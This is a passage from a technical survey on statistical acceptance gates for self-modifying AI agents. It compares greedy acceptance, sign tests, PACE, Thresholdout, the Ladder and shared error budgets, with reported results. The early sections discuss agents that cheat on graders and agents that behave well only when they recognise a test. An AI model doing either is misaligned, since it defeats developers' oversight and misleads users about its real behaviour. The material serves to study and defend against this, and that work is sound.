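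The same choice can decide what a gate accepts. Suppose the incumbent solves 66 of 100 tasks honestly and fails the rest, while a candidate solves 60 honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 25.

| How the gate scores cheating | Incumbent | Candidate |
|--|--|--|
| As success | 66% | 75% |
| Leave those tasks out | 66% | 71% |
| As failure | 66% | 60% |

Leaving out the tasks where the candidate cheated favours it if it cheats mainly on tasks it couldn't solve. Roth and colleagues did find more cheating on harder tasks. Counting cheating as failure avoids this, and a developer can also set a separate limit on cheating attempts.

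### Agents that recognise a test

All these methods observe the agent only during a test. An agent that recognises the test could behave well there and differently with users, and protecting the grader would not reveal this. The agent could recognise the test without seeing the answers, from signs that the situation is artificial, such as an invented company name or a customer who never loses patience.

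In *CheatBench*, agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they said they might be facing a test of honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. Phan and colleagues didn't assign suspicion at random, so this difference doesn't establish how suspicion affects cheating. An agent that finds the planted clue has more reason to suspect a trap and also more opportunity to cheat, which could explain the difference. The comparison also misses agents that suspect a test without saying so.

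Selection could make the problem worse in a self-modifying agent. If a change happens to make the agent more careful only in situations that look like tests, the agent's gate score rises and the gate accepts the change, although users gain nothing. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real cases and giving the agent the same tools, message formats and delays as in normal use. Even so, an agent that is always honest and one that is honest only when it suspects a test can get identical held-out scores.

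## Testing one proposed change

After the grader scores both versions of an agent, the gate must determine whether the difference in scores is meaningful. Most gates keep the candidate whenever it scores higher than the incumbent, a rule ZayxShawn calls greedy acceptance.

### How useless changes get through

Suppose the gate set has 40 tasks and the proposer suggests an edit that makes the agent neither better nor worse, but the two versions get different results on eight of the tasks. On each of those eight, either version is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. The candidate scores higher if it succeeds on at least five of them, which happens 36% of the time. If the proposer submitted 20 such edits, the greedy rule would accept about seven and record a gain of at least five percentage points for each.

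The greedy rule also accepts some harmful edits. A candidate with a 40% chance of winning each of the eight tasks lowers the agent's success rate by about four points, but the rule accepts it 17% of the time.

An agent can even outscore an identical copy of itself. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) scored one unchanged instruction several times on the same school maths problems. Between some pairs of runs, almost 10% of the results switched between right and wrong. The model always chose the most likely next word, so the differences probably came from how the servers grouped requests. At that rate, about four results would switch on a 40-problem test, and the second run would outscore the first 31% of the time.

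### Counting only the tasks where the versions differ

A paired comparison runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and counts only the decisive tasks, those that exactly one version passes. A decisive task is a win if the candidate passes it and a loss if the incumbent does.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the candidate is no better. In that case, it wins each decisive task with a probability of at most one half. If the candidate has w wins among m decisive tasks, the chance of doing at least that well by luck is at most

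p = [ C(m, w) + C(m, w+1) + … + C(m, m) ] / 2^m

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from m. Statisticians call this the exact sign test, or McNemar's test. Five wins and three losses give p = 0.36, and eight wins with no losses give p = 0.004. The difference between wins and losses isn't enough to judge a candidate by. Five wins and no losses raise the score by five tasks, and so do 20 wins and 15 losses, but p is 0.03 in the first case and about 0.25 in the second.

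Pairing removes the luck of which tasks each version receives, but not the randomness in the agent's own behaviour. The method in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) reduces this randomness by giving both versions the same random seed on each task and running them in separate working copies. The seeds probably help less when the edit changes the prompt, because the same random numbers can then select different words.

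A developer also has to decide how much worse a candidate must be for accepting it to count as a mistake. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) treats a candidate as unacceptable only if its true score is lower by at least a margin ε, and tolerates smaller drops. Tolerating a small drop makes sense if the candidate is cheaper or faster, but small drops add up. With a margin of one point, ten tolerated changes could lower the agent's score by almost ten points.

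The sign test also requires the developer to choose the number of tasks in advance. If the developer instead saves money by checking p after every task and stopping once it falls below 0.05, each check gives a useless candidate another chance to pass by luck. A useless candidate tested this way has about a 10% chance of being accepted within the first 18 decisive tasks, twice the intended rate, and the chance keeps rising as testing continues.

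### How PACE accumulates evidence

PACE, ZayxShawn's test, lets the developer check after every task without raising the error rate. It treats the comparison as a series of bets that the candidate will win:

1. Start with evidence E = 1.
2. Run both versions on a task. If both pass or both fail, go to the next one.
3. If the candidate wins, multiply E by 1 + λ. If it loses, multiply E by 1 − λ. The bet λ is the share of the current evidence at stake.
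4. Accept the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed probability of a false acceptance.
5. If the tasks run out first, keep the incumbent.

ZayxShawn sets λ to 0.5 and α to 0.05. A win therefore multiplies the evidence by 1.5, a loss halves it, and the gate accepts the candidate once the evidence reaches 20. Statisticians call this kind of running measure an e-value.

If the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, the bet is fair. The average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If the candidate is worse, the average is below 1. Ville's inequality then limits how often luck can carry the evidence to the threshold:

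P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, imagine a gambler who arrives each night with $1, plays only fair games without borrowing, and goes home on reaching $20. Fair games can't raise the gambler's average wealth above $1, so the gambler can reach $20 on at most one night in 20. If it happened more often, those nights alone would bring the average above $1. This limit applies to the whole evening, so it holds no matter how often anyone counts the money.

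*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026), which uses Ville's inequality in an approval process, allows any measure of evidence that depends only on what has already happened and has no tendency to grow when the null hypothesis is true. A gate may therefore adjust its bet as results come in, provided it sets each bet before the result is known.

Seven straight wins raise the evidence to 17.1, just short of the threshold, and an eighth raises it to 25.6. Any loss has to be offset by further wins. The sign test needs fewer wins, but its 5% error rate holds only if the developer checks the results only once.

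| Losses | Wins PACE needs | Wins the sign test needs at 5% |
|--|--|--|
| 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 |

### Why PACE misses small improvements

A candidate can win only on tasks that the incumbent fails. If the incumbent already solves 33 of 40 gate tasks, the candidate can win at most seven, and PACE will reject even a perfect candidate. The developer can avoid this only by adding tasks or changing the bet or the threshold.

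More tasks don't always help, because at a bet of 0.5 the evidence for a small improvement tends to shrink. Suppose a candidate wins 60% of decisive tasks. After six wins and four losses, its evidence is 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 0.71, lower than at the start. For the evidence to grow over a long series, the win rate p has to satisfy

p × ln 1.5 + (1 − p) × ln 0.5 > 0

which requires p to be above 63%. (The formula uses logarithms because the evidence grows by multiplication.) If the versions differ on 20% of tasks, a 63% win rate corresponds to a gain of about five points. A candidate with a 60% win rate improves the agent by four points, but PACE would accept it less than half the time even with an unlimited supply of tasks.

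A smaller bet lets the test detect smaller gains. At λ = 0.2, the evidence grows if the candidate wins more than 55% of decisive tasks, but the candidate then needs 17 straight wins to pass the gate instead of eight. For a candidate with win rate p, the evidence grows fastest at λ = 2p − 1, so a bet of 0.5 suits candidates that win about 75% of decisive tasks.

Even those candidates usually fail when the gate set is small. The table gives each rule's chance of accepting a candidate when exactly eight of the 40 tasks are decisive. The sign test here is applied only once, at the end.

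| Candidate's true effect | Win rate on decisive tasks | Greedy rule | Sign test at 5% | PACE |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 4 points worse | 40% | 17% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| No difference | 50% | 36% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| 4 points better | 60% | 59% | 11% | 1.7% |
| 10 points better | 75% | 89% | 37% | 10% |

PACE almost never accepts a useless change here, but it also rejects nine out of ten changes that would improve the agent by ten points. With so few decisive tasks, no rule can reliably separate good changes from bad ones.

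### PACE in use

ZayxShawn tested PACE on agents that each combined an editable prompt with a small Qwen2.5 model (0.5 to 3 billion parameters). In each round, a separate language model suggested one edit, which the gate tested on 40 tasks. An acceptance counted as false if the agent's score on the 120 audit tasks did not rise, and as harmful if it fell.

In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained an instruction that badly hurt the agent's performance on school maths problems. Removing it was known to improve performance greatly, while the value of many other edits was uncertain. Each rule had five runs, and the ± figures are standard deviations across those runs.

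| Model size | Rule | Changes accepted per run | False | Harmful | Change in audit accuracy (points) |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | +57 ± 3 |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | +57 ± 4 |
| 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | +54 ± 30 |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | +74 ± 4 |

PACE accepted only the real improvement. The greedy rule's false acceptances did not lower the smaller model's accuracy, and ZayxShawn considers the 20-point difference on the larger model to be within the noise of five runs. But greedy results varied much more, because harmful changes caused large drops in some runs. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

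An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE here. The possible gain was over 50 points, so the experiment hardly tests whether PACE misses small improvements. ZayxShawn therefore repeated it with a milder instruction, whose removal raised the score by about 18 points. PACE gained 14 points with no false acceptances. The greedy rule gained the full 18, but 17% of the changes it accepted were harmful.

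No large improvement was available in the second experiment. The agents answered with some randomness, as agents in use often do, so their gate scores fluctuated. Each model had only three runs.

| Model size | Greedy: changes accepted per run | Greedy: false | Greedy: change in audit accuracy (points) | PACE: changes accepted per run | PACE: change in audit accuracy (points) |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
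| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 ± 3.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 ± 7.0 | 0.3 | −1 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference in the number of accepted changes is too large to be chance, and ZayxShawn found the same pattern on a second maths benchmark and on science questions. The evidence that these changes made agents worse is much weaker. An edit that makes no difference also counts as a false acceptance, so a high false-acceptance rate can mean wasted effort rather than damage. On the largest model, every greedy acceptance was false, but accuracy stayed the same. The 4.9-point drop on the smallest model comes from three runs with quite different results.

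These experiments covered only prompt edits, one family of small models and one proposer. ZayxShawn argues that the same test would work for changes to code or tools, since it needs only paired results, but did not try this. The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so an agent that submits 100 useless changes could have up to five accepted on average. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) points out that a single test covers one fixed comparison, whereas a self-improvement loop makes many on the same tasks. Limiting the error over a whole run takes further measures.

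### When the greedy rule does better

Hu and Tang compared the greedy rule with stricter ones over whole runs, following a plan they wrote beforehand. Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions, starting from a single sentence. In each round the model wrote four versions, and the rule determined whether it kept the best one. One of the stricter rules was McNemar's test at the 5% level. The table shows the gain in points on 600 held-out tasks, averaged over eight runs, with its standard error. In TREC, the model classifies questions; in Banking77, it classifies messages from bank customers; and in GSM8K, it solves school maths problems.

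| Benchmark and model size | Greedy, 16 gate tasks | McNemar, 16 gate tasks | Greedy, 64 gate tasks | McNemar, 64 gate tasks |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 ± 2.9 | 6.3 ± 4.1 | 18.5 ± 1.5 | 14.6 ± 2.7 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.8 | 19.8 ± 0.5 | 13.6 ± 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.5 | −0.2 ± 0.2 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 ± 1.7 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −1.1 ± 1.1 | 2.7 ± 1.8 |

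With 16 gate tasks, the greedy rule accepted 69 changes over 32 runs, and 19 of them lowered held-out accuracy. McNemar's test accepted three, none of which lowered it. But on TREC the test also blocked most of the available improvement, and the larger model gained 12 points less than under the greedy rule. These runs didn't include PACE, but Hu and Tang note that PACE needs at least eight more wins than losses, which 16 tasks rarely provide.

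Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from how much the agents could improve. ZayxShawn's second experiment left almost no room for improvement, so rejecting nearly every change was the right policy. A one-sentence instruction leaves plenty of room for improvement on TREC, so a gate that rejects nearly every change there misses much of the possible gain. The studies still differ on whether the greedy rule makes agents worse when there is little to gain. Hu and Tang saw a decline on Banking77 in early trials, but in the planned runs the greedy rule ended only 0.6 points below the start, which is within the noise.

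How much evidence a gate should demand therefore depends on what the proposer usually produces. Hu and Tang express this as a formula for the smallest measured gain worth accepting:

τ = −μ × e² / s²

Here μ is the average true effect of a proposal, s measures how much true effects vary between proposals, and e is the standard error of the measured gain. The formula accounts for only the next round and assumes bell-shaped, independent errors.

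In Hu and Tang's pilot runs with the 7-billion-parameter model on TREC, μ was +4.9 points and s was 4.8 for the first rewrite, while μ was −7.2 and s was 7.2 for later rewrites. If the standard error is eight points, which is plausible for 16 tasks, the formula accepts a later rewrite only if it scores about nine points better. It accepts a first rewrite that scores up to 13 points worse, because nearly all first rewrites help and 16 tasks provide little evidence against one. With 256 tasks, the standard error falls to about two points, and a later rewrite needs a measured gain of only 0.6 points.

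In practice, a gate based on this reasoning did no better than the greedy rule. With 16 tasks, it ended 2.1 ± 1.1 points lower on average. The formula still gives a good reason to be stricter with a mature agent than with a rough first draft, because the mature agent's next change is more likely to harm it.

### Gains in one place and losses in another

Even a real gain in the average can hide losses. A candidate with 20 wins and 15 losses has broken 15 tasks that used to work, which may matter more to users than the 20 it fixed. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, therefore give losses extra weight. Their agents keep a written skill document, and an optimiser suggests edits to it. With w wins and ℓ losses on the gate set, the gate accepts an edit only if it meets three conditions:

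- w − λℓ is above zero, where λ is now the number of wins needed to make up for one loss.
- A paired test finds that the edit wins more than a share λ/(1 + λ) of decisive tasks. At λ = 2 that share is two-thirds, and it takes eight straight wins to show this at the 5% level.
- The edit breaks no more than a set share of the tasks the agent already solves.

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with the greedy rule on five benchmarks and four models. In 19 of the 20 combinations, accepted edits broke a smaller share of solved tasks under SAGE than under the greedy rule. On one maths benchmark with DeepSeek-V4, the share fell from 36.5% to zero. This is expected from a gate that limits breakage, so the final scores are more informative. SAGE scored higher in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing results task by task, without the significance test, accounted for 6.2 of those points.

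This conflicts with Hu and Tang's results, and it isn't clear why. The SAGE experiments used larger models and longer documents, and the tables give single scores with no margins of error.

Other gates divide the tasks into two groups before testing. One group contains tasks that the change should improve, usually because the incumbent fails them. The other contains tasks that should stay as they are. Cai and colleagues prove when passing both parts of such a gate guarantees a higher average over the whole suite of tasks. Let w now be the share of targeted tasks in the suite, L the average gain on them, and D the average size of the change on the rest, counting rises and falls alike. In the worst case, every change on the rest is a loss, so

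change in suite average ≥ w × L − (1 − w) × D

Suppose the gate requires a gain of at least τ on the targeted tasks and allows a shift of at most δ on the rest. Without sampling error, the suite average must rise if

τ > (1 − w)/w × δ

If 20% of the tasks are targeted and the rest may shift by two points, the gain on the targeted tasks must exceed 4 × 2 = 8 points to outweigh a drop on the others. In a suite of 100 tasks, a two-point drop on the 80 others means 1.6 fewer successes, which the 20 targeted tasks must make up. If only 5% of the tasks were targeted, the required gain would be 38 points.

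Sampling error raises the requirement further. If the measured gain may be off by ε_L and the measured shift by ε_D, the condition becomes

τ > ε_L + (1 − w)/w × (δ + ε_D)

With errors of five points and two points, the required gain in the first example rises from eight points to 21.

The guarantee applies to the suite, whose designer chooses w. Suppose 20% of the suite consists of stolen-account tickets, which make up only 2% of real requests. A change that adds ten points on those tickets and loses two on everything else raises the suite average by 0.4 points but lowers the average for real requests by about 1.8. The limit on shifts is also an average, so a change could stay within it and still ruin a small group of tasks. Replaying individual protected cases can help catch that.

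Small shifts are also hard to measure. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task outside the targeted group, and the gate runs each task once per version, two identical copies will differ on 18% of those tasks. The measured shift is 18 points although nothing has changed, so a two-point limit would reject almost every candidate. Adding tasks doesn't remove this error, because random rises and falls both count as change. Each version would have to attempt each task nearly 300 times to bring the false shift down to two points. Measuring the net change across those tasks avoids this problem, but it lets gains on some tasks hide losses on others.

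Cai and colleagues tried a two-part gate on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming tasks. GPT-5.4 mini produced 288 edits to its own harness, and the gate tested them on 48 tasks at a time. An edit passed only if the results showed, with high confidence, that fixing failed tasks added at least five points to the overall success rate and that the edit broke no more than half of the tasks that had worked. Only two edits passed. In a separate audit, with three attempts at each of 56 tasks, 95 edits appeared to meet similar requirements, though some probably did so by luck.

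At least one of the rejected edits was a real improvement. It fixed seven of the 48 gate tasks, or 14.6%, but with so few tasks, the lower confidence bound on the gain was only 3.8 points. On the audit tasks, the edit raised the number of successful attempts from 56 to 89 out of 168.

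## Controlling errors when the same tasks judge many changes

A gate that accepts 5% of useless changes will let some through if the proposer submits enough of them. After 20, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing every candidate on new tasks doesn't prevent this, because each test is another chance to pass by luck.

Most developers can't supply new tasks for every candidate, so they reuse the same gate set. Each decision to accept or reject a candidate gives the proposer some information about the gate tasks, and later candidates can become tailored to those tasks.

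### How accept and reject decisions leak information

Suppose a shop's gate set contains 140 emailed refund requests, 20 from each day of the week. The right decision depends on facts missing from the emails, so any rule will be right about half the time on future requests. The agent starts by refusing everything. The proposer, which has never seen the gate tasks, suggests approving all requests that arrive on a Monday, then all that arrive on a Tuesday, and so on. A greedy gate accepts each rule that happens to be right for more than half of that day's 20 requests.

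After seven proposals, the agent gets about 59% of the gate tasks right on average. With narrower rules that each cover two requests, 70 proposals would raise the gate score to about 75%, but the agent would still get 50% of future requests right. The proposer didn't need the emails or answers, since it could learn from the Monday rule being accepted that most Monday requests in the gate set deserved approval. If the shop had used new requests for each test, some of the same useless rules would have passed, but the agent's score on each new set would have stayed near 50%.

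Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, limit this damage by counting the answers a proposer could have received. Suppose the gate reveals only whether it accepts each candidate. Each possible series of decisions then leads to one next candidate, so the number of candidates that could ever arise is some finite N. For any one of them, the chance that its score on n gate tasks is off by more than τ is at most 2e^(−2τ²n). The chance that this happens to any of them is therefore at most

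N × 2e^(−2τ²n)

The table applies this formula to a gate that should, with 95% probability, score every candidate within ten points of its true performance.

| What the gate set judges | Possible candidates (N) | Tasks needed |
|--|--|--|
| One candidate | 1 | 185 |
| 100 candidates, all written before the first test | 100 | 415 |
| 100 candidates, each written after the earlier decisions; testing stops at the fifth acceptance | 79 million | 1,100 |
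| The same, with no limit on acceptances | 2¹⁰⁰ | 3,650 |

A gate that rarely accepts changes leaks less, because the proposer learns little from one more rejection. These figures are for the worst case, and an ordinary proposer would do less damage. But the experiments in the previous section used gate sets of 16 to 64 tasks, far too few for any such guarantee. A gate that also reveals exact scores or failed tasks leaks much more.

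### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed a method, Thresholdout, that reports scores and still protects the held-out tasks. A developer of a self-modifying agent could apply it to the development and gate sets as follows:

1. Choose a threshold T, such as one percentage point, and a budget B.
2. Score each candidate on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than T plus some random noise, report the development score.
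4. Otherwise, report the gate score with random noise added, and reduce B by one.
5. When B reaches zero, stop answering.

If the development score is already accurate, the proposer learns only that it is accurate. The noise limits how much any single gate task can influence an answer, a property known as differential privacy, so the answers are of little use for fitting individual tasks.

Dwork and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − β, every score reported before the budget runs out is within τ of the truth. For m candidates, the number of gate tasks must be at least of the order of

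ln(m/β) / τ² × min{ B, √( B × ln( ln(m/β) / τ ) ) }

The number of candidates appears only inside a logarithm, so a large gate set can judge very many of them. The tighter limit is on B, the number of times the two scores may disagree. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the number of held-out tasks.

This restriction is serious for self-modifying agents, which often do much better on development tasks than on new ones. For example, one of the evolving texts described earlier scored 100% on the tasks it had learned from and 66.7% on the test. A proposer with gaps that large would soon use up the budget.

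The constants in the proof are also far too large for most gates. With 100 candidates, a ten-point error, 95% confidence and a budget of five, the theorem requires about 6.9 million tasks. Dwork and colleagues mention that tighter constants are possible. In practice, a developer would have to add much less noise than the theorem requires, and so lose its guarantee.

### The Ladder

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) solve an easier problem that arises in machine-learning competitions. Teams submit programs repeatedly, and the leaderboard shows each team's best score so far, which is the only score that has to be accurate.

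The Ladder keeps the posted best score R and a step size η. If a submission scores more than R + η, the leaderboard posts that score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, R stays the same, and the team learns only that its submission didn't improve enough.

The posted score can rise at most 1/η times, however many submissions a team makes. This leaves relatively few possible histories, and the same counting argument applies. If η equals the error ε that the organiser will tolerate, the number of tasks needed grows roughly as 1/ε³. Halving the error takes about eight times as many tasks, compared with four times for a single submission. With 100 submissions and a five-point step, keeping every score within five points of the truth takes about 11,400 tasks at 95% confidence, while a single submission needs about 740.

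According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the requirement rises to roughly M/ε³ when a team holds M accounts, because the leaderboard gives separate results to each account. The same would happen if several proposers shared a gate set and exchanged results.

Blum and Hardt report that the Ladder withstood practical attacks and worked well on real submissions from Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions. The Ladder would miss more improvements if it were used as a gate for agents. A competing team keeps work that falls short of the step, so several small gains can eventually add up to a full step. If a gate discards every rejected candidate, three separate three-point improvements will all fail to clear a five-point step.

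### Why human competitions are an imperfect guide

Years of competition on the same test data have led to much less overfitting than the worst case allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for the widely used benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. This pattern would be hard to explain if the best old scores had come mainly from overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

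Automated proposers may do more damage. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and the usual ImageNet test has 50,000, while many agents' gates have only a few dozen tasks. Competition organisers often limit how many times a team may submit and how precisely they report its score. But a self-modifying agent can submit candidates day and night, and many systems let the proposer read what went wrong on each task.

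*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* includes a test of an agent on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The same 20 questions provided feedback to an automated proposer of changes and determined which changes a greedy gate accepted. Over five runs, the average gain on those questions reached 24.4 points. On 100 separate test questions, the agent gained 5.1 points after the first round but was 2.2 points below its starting score by the tenth.

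One accepted change stored a question and answer about a Lady Gaga remix album in the agent's memory. The agent then answered that question correctly. But it also retrieved the memory for other questions containing the word "album", so it could read fewer source paragraphs for them. On the test, 13 questions scored worse and none scored better, and the average fell from 54.6% to 48.0%.

This experiment shows that automated proposers can overfit quickly when they see the gate questions and answers. It doesn't measure how much they would overfit from accept and reject decisions alone. A developer who reveals only those decisions is probably in a situation closer to the Kaggle competitions, but with far fewer tasks.

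### When every approval permits a small loss

Using new tasks for every test would stop the leak, but mistakes would still accumulate over a long series of changes. Statisticians studied this problem in medical software before most self-modifying agents existed. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021), which Wu and colleagues describe, examines prediction models that manufacturers keep updating.

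As with agents, small losses add up if a rule approves any new version that isn't much worse than the current one. Feng and colleagues call the resulting decline bio-creep.

Suppose a program finds 90% of fractures, and the rule lets each update lose up to two percentage points. Six updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass, leaving the program finding only 81%. If the manufacturer also compared each version with the original, it would reject the second update, which is three points below. This example assumes perfect measurement, but comparing with a fixed version limits the total decline even when scores are noisy.

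Feng and colleagues studied limits on both the number and the share of bad approvals. One of their policies limits the probability of making even one bad approval over an unlimited period. They found that such policies become less able to approve good versions as they use up their allowance for error.

### One error budget for the whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine, developed by Wu and colleagues, applies a similar limit to self-modifying systems. It controls the probability of accepting even one change that is no better than the incumbent. The developer sets an error budget δ, such as 5%, and the kth test may use

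α_k = δ / [k(k+1)]

These amounts never add up to more than δ, because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1) and the intermediate terms cancel. The first test gets half the budget, or 2.5%, and the tenth gets about 0.045%. A test uses its share even if the gate rejects the candidate.

Suppose the gate uses PACE's betting test with a bet of 0.5. The test accepts a candidate once the evidence reaches 1/α_k, so the first test needs 10 straight wins and the tenth needs 19. If the developer knows there will be at most 40 tests, they can divide the error budget evenly or let each test's share fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/k. The table shows the straight wins needed under each plan and when every candidate gets a separate 5%.

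| Test | Separate 5% each | δ/[k(k+1)] | In proportion to 1/k | Even split |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1st | 8 | 10 | 11 | 17 |
| 10th | 8 | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| 40th | 8 | 26 | 21 | 17 |

The guarantee has a short proof. Let H_k mean that candidate k is no better than the incumbent, and let A_k mean that the gate accepts it. Given everything that happened earlier, a valid test accepts such a candidate with probability at most α_k. Therefore

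P(H_k and A_k) ≤ α_k

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(any false acceptance) ≤ α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + … ≤ δ

The tests don't have to be independent, and the proposer may learn from all the earlier ones. If no false acceptance occurs, every accepted change is an improvement, and the agent's true score never falls as long as the target and the mix of incoming tasks stay the same. However, an accepted change might itself alter which tasks arrive.

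Each test must still be valid given what the proposer already knows, and reusing tasks can break this condition. Wu and colleagues show that a gate may reuse a fixed pool of tasks if it draws a new random sample after the candidate is final. The guarantee applies only to performance on that pool. An agent that has memorised half the answers has improved on the pool, so the gate can accept it without violating the guarantee, even if it does no better for users.

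### What the budget gained and cost

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a problem where they knew every candidate's true value. A program estimated the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into strips, and its score was the share of areas it estimated accurately enough. Each proposal changed the number of strips. A quick screening on eight tasks rejected candidates that showed no gain, and the rest went on to a test of up to 1,024 tasks drawn from the same 36 curves. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each of two accuracy requirements. These are the results for the looser one.

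| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Task comparisons per run |
|--|--|--|--|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test for each candidate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then tests with a shared error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Under screening alone, every run with a false acceptance included a harmful change, so eight tasks were clearly too few. But the 76.5% figure doesn't support the shared budget, because the separate 5% tests also prevented every error and used fewer resources. Under the stricter accuracy requirement, screening alone made no false acceptances and reached the same final score as the other two methods.

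The budget did prevent errors in a second set of simulations, which mixed beneficial, useless and harmful changes in four settings. With the budget, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs had a false acceptance, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with separate 5% tests. Nearly all the additional errors were harmless because the accepted changes made no difference. With separate tests, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change in any setting.

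However, the gate missed more improvements with the budget than with the separate tests. When the best changes won 62.5% of comparisons and the mix of proposals stayed fixed, it accepted an average of 5.0 beneficial changes per run with the budget, compared with 5.4 with the separate tests. When the best changes won only 55%, it accepted 0.3 instead of 1.3 and finished with about a quarter as much total improvement.

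A small error allowance makes weak improvements hard to detect with any test. With at most 512 comparisons, a change that wins 55% of them has a 28.7% chance of passing Wu and colleagues' test at the 5% level. At the stricter level for the tenth test, that chance falls to 4.6%. The best possible test would accept the change only 14.6% of the time at that level, so a developer would need more tasks to detect it much more often.

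The method has had only a brief trial on real machine learning. The gate tested two changes to the training of an image classifier, using 25,000 comparisons for each. It accepted the first, which had 3,941 wins and 954 losses, and rejected the second, which had 401 wins and 405 losses. On 12,804 separate audit images, the first change raised accuracy by 12.0 points, and the second would have raised it by only 0.04 points. Separate tests at the 5% level would have led to the same decisions.

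### Limiting the share of bad changes

A developer may be willing to accept a few bad changes in return for more good ones. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* presents TRUST, a gate that limits their share instead of trying to avoid them all. It calls this share the false evolution rate:

expected value of (accepted changes that lower the true score by ε or more) / (all accepted changes)

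A run with no accepted changes counts as zero. TRUST keeps the rate at or below a limit q, provided its assumptions hold. The paper sets q to 30% and the tolerance ε to ten points, so a change that lowers the agent's score by nine points doesn't count as a violation.

TRUST makes its tests easier after each acceptance, because one bad change is a smaller share of six accepted changes than of one. In its simplest form, the test in round t has the level

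α_t = (q/T) × (R + 1)

where T is the planned number of rounds and R is the number of changes accepted so far, with an upper limit on α_t. With q at 30% and 30 rounds, the level is 1% before the first acceptance and 6% after five acceptances. The Statistical Gödel Machine's tests, by contrast, keep getting stricter.

In the full version, a language model reads the candidate and the history and adjusts the allowance for that round before the gate runs any tasks. If the model judges poorly, it can waste the allowance, but the total charge still can't exceed q. The final HotpotQA score was 44.9% with this guidance and 43.8% without it, a difference within the noise.

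### The correction for reused tasks

TRUST draws up to 40 tasks in each round from a pool of 200 and then returns them to the pool. By the start of the sixth round, it has typically used about two-thirds of the pool, and by the start of the eleventh, nearly 90%. A change therefore needs better results to pass the gate when the gate is likely to draw a task it has already used.

For each task, let D be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's. TRUST rescales this difference to Y = (1 + D)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. A candidate counts towards the evidence for acceptance only to the extent that Y exceeds

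(1 − ε)/2 + ζβ

where ζ is the probability that the next task has appeared before and β is the strength of the correction. With the researchers' values, ε = 0.10 and β = 0.01, the bar is 0.45 for new tasks and 0.46 when every task is a repeat. On the original scale, the bar rises from a ten-point loss to an eight-point loss.

The guarantee therefore assumes that reuse makes an unacceptable candidate look at most two points better than the tolerance limit. The researchers acknowledge that they don't show how to determine the right correction from data. In the earlier experiment with 20 fully visible questions, the gap between the gain on those questions and the gain on the test reached about 27 points. That gap built up over ten rounds with much heavier reuse, so it isn't an estimate for the 200-task pool, but it does show that a two-point allowance can't be assumed to be enough. If the assumption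 is wrong, scores from the same pool won't reveal the error.

The experiments varied β on HotpotQA with one model. Without a correction, 23% of accepted changes failed to improve the test score, compared with 10% at β = 0.01. The standard errors were 15 and 10 points, so the difference could be due to chance. At β = 0.05, the final gain fell from 11.6 points to 2.8.

### How TRUST compared with other gates

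The main experiment tested two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, on the reading benchmark DROP, the programming benchmark APPS and HotpotQA. Each gate had five runs of 30 rounds for each of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and the researchers measured the results on 300 test tasks. The initial harness contained deliberate faults, such as an instruction on HotpotQA to answer with the first title the agent saw.

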